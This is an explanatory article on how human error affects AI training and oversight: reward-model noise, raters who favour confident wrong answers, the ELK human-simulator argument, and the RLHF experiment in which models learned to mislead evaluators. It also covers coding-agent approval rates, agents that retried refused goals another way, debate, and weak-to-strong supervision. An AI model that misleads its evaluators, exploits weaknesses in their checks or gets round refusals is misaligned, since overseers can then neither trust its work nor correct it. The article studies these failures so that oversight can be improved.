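A test generator's usual score includes faults that people would overlook, but a builder can correct for this. Suppose a tool's tests expose 80% of the faults in a program and people recognise 67% of those, the median in Honfi and Micskei's first experiment. The person and the tool together then find

$$0.80 \times 0.67 \approx 0.54$$

or 54% of the faults. A rival tool that exposes only 65% of the faults, but with tests so clear that people recognise 90% of them, finds 58%. Ranking the two tools by the faults they expose would favour the wrong one.

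The discount is smaller if several tests expose the same fault. If people's errors on three such tests were independent, they would notice the fault in at least one test 96% of the time, and the first tool's score would recover to 77%. If whatever hides the fault in one test also hides it in the others, the score stays at 54%. Tests from the same generator often resemble one another, so the true figure is probably between the two.

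Evaluations should count false alarms separately from missed faults. The students in that experiment also misjudged 25% of the correct tests. If a tool generates 100 tests and five of them encode a fault, people with these error rates will correctly flag about three and wrongly flag about 24. For seven out of every eight reports, a programmer would look for a fault that does not exist.

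## Training AI systems on answers that contain errors

A single wrong answer in a debugging session can misdirect the whole search. A reward model is trained on many thousands of preference labels and averages over them, so AI developers can tolerate error rates that would make a debugger useless. But averaging removes only random errors, and the model still learns the systematic ones.

### How random errors affect a reward model

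The usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the replies' scores. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. Comparisons alone therefore can't show that both replies are bad. The difference can be calculated from how often people prefer one reply to the other. If they prefer A 80% of the time, A leads by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points.

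Now suppose that people click the wrong button with probability $\epsilon$, whichever reply they prefer. A label favours A if the person preferred A and clicked correctly, or preferred B and misclicked:

$$q = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon$$

With $p$ at 0.8 and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, this comes to 0.74. A reward model that doesn't account for misclicks will learn a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05 points. That is about a quarter smaller than the gap would be without misclicks, but A still scores higher. As long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong, the labels for a pair tend to favor the preferred answer.

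Large gaps shrink more than small ones:

| People who prefer the better reply | True gap | Labels that favour it, with 10% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89% | 2.11 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 90% | 2.20 |

At this flip rate, no two replies can appear more than 2.2 points apart, so a dangerous reply may look only slightly worse than a poor one.

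Uneven shrinkage can even put two replies in the wrong order if people never compare them directly. Suppose people compare A only with D, and A's true lead is 5 points. They also compare B with C and C with D, where the true leads are 2 points each. B is therefore 4 points ahead of D and 1 point behind A. If 10% of answers are flipped, A's learned lead over D is 2.14 points. The two smaller leads shrink to about 1.4 points each, which puts B 2.83 points ahead of D and therefore above A. This can't happen if people compare every pair equally often. A real reward model also learns from similarities between replies, which should make such reversals rarer.

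Flips also make each label less informative. For closely matched replies, the number of labels needed to find the better one grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate. Compared with labeling without flips, it takes about 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% flip rate, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Building the error rate into the formula

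A developer who knows the flip rate $\epsilon$ can undo the shrinkage by fitting $(1-2\epsilon)p+\epsilon$ to the labels instead of $p$. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, an early exception to the perfect-oracle assumption. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. A random answer is right half the time, so the flip rate is 5% and the formula becomes $0.9p+0.05$.

The reason for the error term was that people have a constant chance of error, even when one clip is far better than the other. Without the term, the formula treats such errors as nearly impossible. If the reward model puts one clip 10 points ahead and a contractor picks the other, the penalty is 10.0, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. With the error term, the penalty is only 3.0, and a single mistake affects the scores less.

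*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and estimates the figure from the data instead. Assuming too high a rate exaggerates preferences. If the true flip rate is 10% but a developer assumes 20%, and labels favour A 74% of the time, the developer will infer a true preference of 90% for A and a lead of 2.2 points instead of 1.39.

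Christiano and colleagues also compared people with a simulated oracle that never erred. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. People did better than the oracle on one robot, apparently because the researchers had asked them to favour clips in which it stood upright. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 from the oracle. Randomly flipping 11% of labels could explain a loss of that size, but the researchers also suspected that contractors had judged by different standards and worked at uneven speeds.

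Label smoothing, a popular alternative, moves the learned gap further from its true value. It replaces each label with a slightly less certain one, so labels that favour A 74% of the time count as about 69%. Flipped labels had already reduced the gap from 1.39 to 1.05, and smoothing reduces it to 0.81. Smoothing may still stop a model from memorising individual bad labels.

### Experiments that add random errors

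Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how random errors in preference labels affect a language model trained on them. They trained a large reward model on human preference labels and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model then wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and software labelled each pair by those scores, with between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. The researchers trained the smaller model on these labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and counted how often its new outputs beat its old ones.

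When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the original model more than half the time. Training made the model worse only at 50%, where labels carry no information. The steep drop near 50% is what one would expect if the value of a label falls with the square of $1-2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate.

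This tolerance seems at odds with the robot experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which leading algorithms often did poorly when one label in ten was wrong. Part of the difference is that outperforming an untrained version of the same model is an easier test than training a robot to walk.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: labels flipped at a constant rate, labels flipped more often when two scores were close, and random mistakes in the scores themselves. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, so the researchers concluded that harm depends on the rate of errors rather than their type. That conclusion holds only for errors with no pattern a model could learn, because none of the three types consistently favoured, for example, longer or more confident replies. The experiment also could not have detected errors that the original labellers shared, because the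 reward model that defined the correct answers was trained on their labels.

Other experiments confirm that standard training tolerates randomly flipped labels and that some remedies add little. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels reduced the share of preferences that a DPO-trained model predicted correctly from 63.63% to 55.23%. For cDPO, a version with label smoothing, the share fell from 63.48% to 55.31%. Even before the flips, the dataset contained an unknown share of errors.

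Most of these remedies assume that a noisy label differs from the true one with a fixed probability. *ROPO* (2024) defines noisy labels this way and calls the assumption standard. It also argues that it makes no difference whether errors in preference labels favour the first reply or the second, since swapping the replies swaps the label. This is right for errors that depend on the replies' position, but it doesn't cover errors that depend on their content.

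### What systematic errors teach

Suppose one reply is confident and wrong, another is hesitant and right, and 70% of raters prefer the first. A reward model trained on their choices will score the confident reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. A hundred labels would narrow the estimate of the raters' preference to between about 60% and 78%, and ten thousand would narrow it to between 69% and 71%. Collecting more labels therefore makes the reward model reproduce the raters' error more precisely.

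Correcting for random flips makes this worse. If the developer assumes 10% of the labels are misclicks, the 70% becomes 75%, and the wrong reply's lead grows to 1.10 points.

Reinforcement learning magnifies the preference. Developers usually train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty, weighted by $\tau$, for drifting from its starting behaviour. The best solution multiplies the starting odds between two replies by $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$, where the gap is the difference between their scores. With a gap of 0.85 and a $\tau$ of 0.25, a model that first chose the confident reply 20% of the time will end up choosing it 88% of the time. Randomly flipped answers would only have shrunk a correct gap, and a smaller $\tau$ could have made up for that.

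The argument that raters favour confident errors is stronger than the evidence for it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people often pick a confident, slightly wrong reply over a hedged, accurate one because it seems more complete, but the paper offers no new data. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared outputs before and after RLHF and found that the share of replies with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. These two trends are consistent with the idea that ratings reward misleading language, but they don't prove that one caused the other.

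Developers can turn some systematic errors into random ones. If raters tend to favour whichever reply they see first, showing the replies in random order spreads the error evenly, and a reward model that scores each reply separately cannot learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues name presentation order and surface wording among the features that a model should not learn. Random ordering does not remove a bias towards confident replies, because the confidence is part of the reply itself.

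### Predicting the rater instead of the truth

A stronger system may learn to work out what the rater will believe, besides learning to give confident answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this case with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others produce the same picture by swapping it for a fake or tampering with the camera.

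The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the picture. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenes that people can judge with confidence, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about scenes that people can't judge.

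Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" translates the facts in the predictor's state into human terms. A "human simulator" infers what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. On easy scenes the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and training can't distinguish between them. When tampering fools the person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

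Systematic errors in the training answers favour the human simulator over the direct translator when the two would otherwise score equally. Suppose a trick fools every labeller in 20 of 10,000 training scenes. The direct translator's answers for those 20 scenes count as wrong, and the human simulator's count as right. Random slips have no such effect, since neither reporter can predict them. By this argument, systematic errors can do harm even when they are far too rare to noticeably change an average score.

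Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat data errors as a secondary problem. They suggest penalising only answers that a person is sure are worse than an alternative, having an AI critic point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. If training uses a billion examples, they would want an error rate of about one in a billion, which they think is achievable for judgements people are highly confident in. That seems optimistic, because the lowest error rates researchers have measured in people checking programs are around 1%, and Northcutt and colleagues found image labels that were wrong even when five out of five workers agreed.

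They mainly worry that training could produce the human simulator even with perfect answers, if simulating a person is easier for a network than translating its own knowledge. Several proposals are meant to make the simulator harder to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describes it.

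The argument shows what could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. It is a deliberate worst-case analysis, in which one plausible imagined failure is enough to reject a training method. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks tend to learn the translator or the simulator.

### An experiment on misleading evaluators

The best-known experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

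For the story task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model based on the public's votes between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a trial had shown that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers evaluated the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run them. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

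People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' error rates rose in all three set-ups:

| | All judgements wrong, before and after | False passes among wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
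| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the evaluators' own tests, while faulty programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. In one example, the later program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often.

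In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious flaws. In the story task, the reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The language model received only the opening of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Neither fact appears in the original paper. Its first author told them that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either, but they reply that those judges had other aids.

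Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing context therefore explains most of the original model's failure to learn the task, and the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain the rest of the result.

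Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific set-up or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. The measured error rates still show that these outputs fooled more evaluators. The experiment shows what training produces when the judge can't check an answer and the model can't work it out, so that persuasion is the only way to a higher score. It no longer shows that ordinary RLHF would produce such outputs. Chandna and colleagues point out that developers would normally try to avoid leaving out context in this way, but consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models. The same situation could also arise on tasks too difficult for the people judging them.

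### When a model outperforms its supervisor

Imperfect supervision can also work better than the human-simulator argument suggests. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues proposed a way to study this. A small language model stands in for the fallible supervisor and labels a set of questions. A much larger model trains on those labels alone, and the researchers check its answers against the truth. If the larger model copied its supervisor perfectly, it would be only as accurate as the small one. Instead, a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the accuracy gap between the two.

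One explanation is that the large model has already learned the task well in its earlier training, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do, so the supervisor's errors act as noise. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate. If its errors follow no pattern, a model that learns the underlying rule could approach 100% accuracy. But if the errors all come from one wrong rule that the model can also learn, the model may stay at 80%.

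Theorists have since proposed more specific conditions for a student model to outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the earlier explanations into three groups: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training more strongly discourages it from fitting every label, or its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance and finds that the teacher must be fairly accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's mistakes. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting quantities has a lower error than its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree.

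Overfitting to a supervisor's errors resembles a shift from a translator, which reports what the model knows, to a simulator, which predicts what the supervisor would say. Early in training, the student model uses the labels to identify relevant knowledge it already has. Later, it can reduce its loss further only by predicting the supervisor's mistakes.

Newer methods are meant to prevent this by leaving out labels that are probably wrong. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful labels from an unreliable set for reasoning in biology. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to identify, from a model's internal activity, which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust. The paper reports that models with weak supervisors had generally still performed worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels were especially harmful when the new questions differed from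 the training questions.

These results are encouraging for random errors and for mistakes that a strong model can recognise. They are weaker evidence about human supervisors, because a large model may learn human errors much more easily than those of a small model. Its training data contains a vast amount of human writing, including people's misconceptions, but it has no special reason to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes.

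### Weighting labels by the reliability of raters

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published a different method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which uses several people's labels for the same pair. It works in four steps.

1. **Estimate reliability.** A version of the Dawid–Skene method infers the likely true preference for each pair, and how often each rater matches it.
2. **Choose the labels.** RGPO trains on the inferred preference instead of the majority vote, and drops pairs that it infers to be ties.
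3. **Measure consensus.** It adds up the reliability of the raters on each side, leaving out those who voted for a tie. If $P$ is one side's share of the total, the consensus is $s = 1-H(P)$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. This is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
4. **Weight the pair.** Training multiplies the pair's influence by $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises with consensus.

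With $\lambda$ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, so the divided vote still has more than half the influence of the unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, two datasets of human labels and three training methods, including DPO. On one dataset, adding RGPO to DPO raised the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most other results also improved, but some got worse. For example, the Qwen model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, another of the training methods. On the first dataset, adding RGPO to SimPO raised the Qwen model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 69.1% to 85.4%. On the second dataset, SimPO alone cut the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval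 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO added, it fell only to 25.6%.

The researchers also removed each part in turn. Using the inferred labels without the weights gave 45.4% on Arena-Hard, so the labels account for more than half of the 2.9-point gain. Using the weights without the inferred labels gave 42.5%, worse than plain DPO. A much simpler method, dropping the pairs that raters had said they were least confident about, reached 45.2%.

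Some of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs rather than from knowing how reliable each rater is. Under simple voting, about 12% of pairs were ties, but RGPO inferred ties for 29% of the pairs in one dataset and 32% in the other. The second dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels listed first as one rater's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The reliabilities estimated for that dataset may not describe any actual person, yet the method still mostly helped.

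RGPO can correct random errors, because a careless rater often disagrees with the others and loses influence. It can also correct a misconception that only one rater holds. But it can't correct an error that most raters share, and neither can the Dawid–Skene method it relies on. If all five raters prefer the confident wrong reply, their agreement gives the pair the highest possible weight.

The method can give shared errors slightly more influence. Suppose raters all agree on the right reply in 60% of pairs, all agree on the wrong one in 10%, and split 3 to 2 in the other 30%. With the weights above, the shared errors make up 11.4% of the total weight instead of 10%. If RGPO also drops half of the split pairs as ties, that share rises to 12.7%.

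A higher win rate may not reveal the problem, because automatic evaluators decide the winners on such benchmarks. If they share the raters' preference for confident replies, a model that has learned the error will score well. Detecting the error requires information that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgement, such as gold questions on which the appealing reply is known to be wrong, or tasks whose results a computer can check.

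## Relying on people to approve or judge what AI systems do

People still answer questions about AI systems after training ends. Many systems are now agents that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and some ask the user's permission before taking an action. People also judge finished work that is hard to check. One wrong answer matters more after training than during it, because a single harmful command, once approved, can delete a database.

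### What an approval rate measures

Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept almost all of its permission requests. An early Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. In August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

An approval rate is not an error rate, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its user misses 30% of the harmful ones and refuses 5% of the harmless ones:

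| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests | 3 | 7 |
| 990 harmless requests | about 940 | about 50 |

Three of the ten harmful actions go ahead, and only about 12% of the refusals are right. The approval rate is 94%. Refusing the same number of requests at random would give the same approval rate but let through about nine of the harmful actions.

Only 0.3% of the approved actions are harmful, which may be acceptable if the user can undo them. If a single harmful action would be a disaster, approval is a weak safeguard, because the chance of catching all ten harmful requests is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. To catch all ten 95% of the time, a person would have to miss no more than about one harmful request in 200. Needless refusals are also a problem, because someone who finds that seven out of eight refusals only delayed the work has a good reason to stop refusing.

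### How many harmful requests people catch

Researchers usually measure how often people miss harmful requests by planting some. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, where one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

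Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so people may be more careful at work. The stakes were low from the start, so they don't explain why the catch rate fell during sessions. It may have fallen because the testers who saw 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who don't work in software. One group of 34 supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, approving or denying each one. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, or 73% overall. If only 1% of the actions had gone beyond the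 tasks and people had approved each kind at the same rate, they would have approved 94% overall, about as many as Claude Code's users do. An overall approval rate is therefore very weak evidence of how people treat the rare requests that go beyond the task.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user might welcome a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight even if they hadn't asked for it. In this group, 88% let the assistant make that call, while 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

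Another 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. In this group, 60% of the actions that exceeded the tasks went ahead, mostly because people approved them when asked. Yan recruited some of these participants separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but letting people set their own rules didn't guarantee better protection.

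### Habit and missing information

People may check less carefully as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. They left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

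Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved, which would also give reviewers less to comment on. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview-based study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

People who carefully review an agent's code can also overlook its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code will not reveal that the agent read a password file or deleted data while writing it.

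Sometimes a request for approval doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a user who reads only the command has to guess what it will do.

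### Fewer requests with better evidence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information helps. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

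Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
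| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of those two prompts.

With the fullest prompt, people answering the 1,000 requests would approve two or three harmful actions instead of five or six. They would also needlessly refuse about 140 requests instead of 80, and spend about nine hours instead of four and a half. Few people would keep that up, so detailed prompts make sense only if people see far fewer requests.

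Suppose software approves the 900 requests that look safest and shows the person the other 100, including nine of the ten harmful ones. With the original error rates, the person refuses only about five harmless requests, and 58% of refusals are correct. But nearly four harmful actions go ahead, because the software approves one and the person misses an average of 2.7 of the other nine. For the filter to reduce harm, the person must miss fewer than 22% of the harmful requests that remain. That may be possible, because the person has more time for each request and people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are more common. But with the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people still missed 24%.

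An automated check can also replace the person. The check Anthropic tested blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to testers. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. A second reviewer adds little when it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

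The check is less reliable on real cases than on planted ones. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its users wanted, and that version missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

An agent whose request is refused may try to reach the same goal another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests and watched the agent carry on with a different approach. If a person mistakenly approves 30% of harmful requests, and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that the person approves at least one is 66%. An approval system should therefore limit retries. Claude Code's automated mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row.

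A company can measure its own approvers' errors with a version of gold questions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing approvers proposals that are wrong but harmless, and stopping these before they take effect. The share that people approve is a false-pass rate, which the company can't calculate from records of ordinary approvals.

### When AI helps people check

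AI can also help people judge work, but this doesn't always make them more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was more accurate than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

Code review shows a similar limit. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in code, outperformed individual people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that teams of people and CriticGPT did not outperform the model alone. The teams did, however, report fewer bugs that didn't exist.

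Jain and colleagues looked for a better way to divide fact-checking between people and AI. They used 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models, which careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes. The AI also reported its confidence in each judgement. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Using majority votes for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

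The researchers then gave people different kinds of help from the same AI. When people saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the same 280 sentences went to people, they must have been right about 85% of them.

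As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A builder therefore needs to keep measuring whether an assistant helps, since a result from people's first session may not hold later.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 participants questions that most people couldn't answer from their own knowledge. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. When an AI is right three times out of four, a three-point loss on its right answers cancels a nine-point gain on its wrong ones. Encouraging doubt is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right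 one.

In a second study, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Hossain and colleagues mention an interface that helped people find errors in agents' records more quickly but also made them falsely confident.

### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate, a method that shows a person both sides of a question. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the person judges which is right. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent could expose them.

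In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements, and judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, one AI argued for a single answer, which was false half the time, and accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%.

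Debate improved the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but this result alone doesn't show that it made them better than chance. The researchers had made sure that about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing at random would therefore have raised their accuracy by nearly nine points. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval for the final accuracy of 47% to 67%.

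Combining judges' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. Confidence also predicted accuracy better here than in the ontology studies. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

Other experiments also suggest that debate helps human judges more than a single adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Carro and colleagues note that earlier studies found clearer benefits when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen. Without such an advantage, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly.

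These results don't show what would happen if developers trained the debaters to win. A debater can learn to exploit a misconception that judges share. Similarly, after Wen and colleagues trained their models, people found the models' wrong answers harder to catch.

### A procedure that allows for answers that are always wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts by treating the person as a random function:

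$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

Here $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For each question, the person has some probability of giving each answer. Asking the same question repeatedly helps only if the right answer is the one the person is most likely to give.

A debate can break a large question into many small ones and ask the person about only a few of them. Irving considers procedures that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, and asks what would make them safe when people always get some questions wrong. He assumes the person is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which questions those are.

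His proposal changes the rules of the debate, in which one AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may now replace the person's answers with any others, as long as the affected questions make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the total. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any errors within that limit.

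Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overturn ten answers. If Alice's argument depends on a single answer, Bob will overturn that answer and the argument will fail. Her argument succeeds if any one of eleven answers would be enough to prove it, so the rule requires her to supply the redundancy that an efficient debugger leaves out.

The safety of a debate depends heavily on which distribution of questions $\mu$ describes. Irving points out that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions on which people are nearly always wrong. Developers can observe which questions the trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

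Bob also has to decide in advance which answers to reject, and the full list would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Developers could test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. Working out a good strategy beforehand may still be very hard, and Irving has no solution to that.

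### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check $\varepsilon$ by experiment. For many important questions, there are no true answers to compare with people's answers. Dai also worried that a true statement might depend on very few answers. For example, whether a particular computer program ever stops running may depend on a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs. Bob could reject every relevant answer without exceeding the limit, and Alice would lose despite being right.

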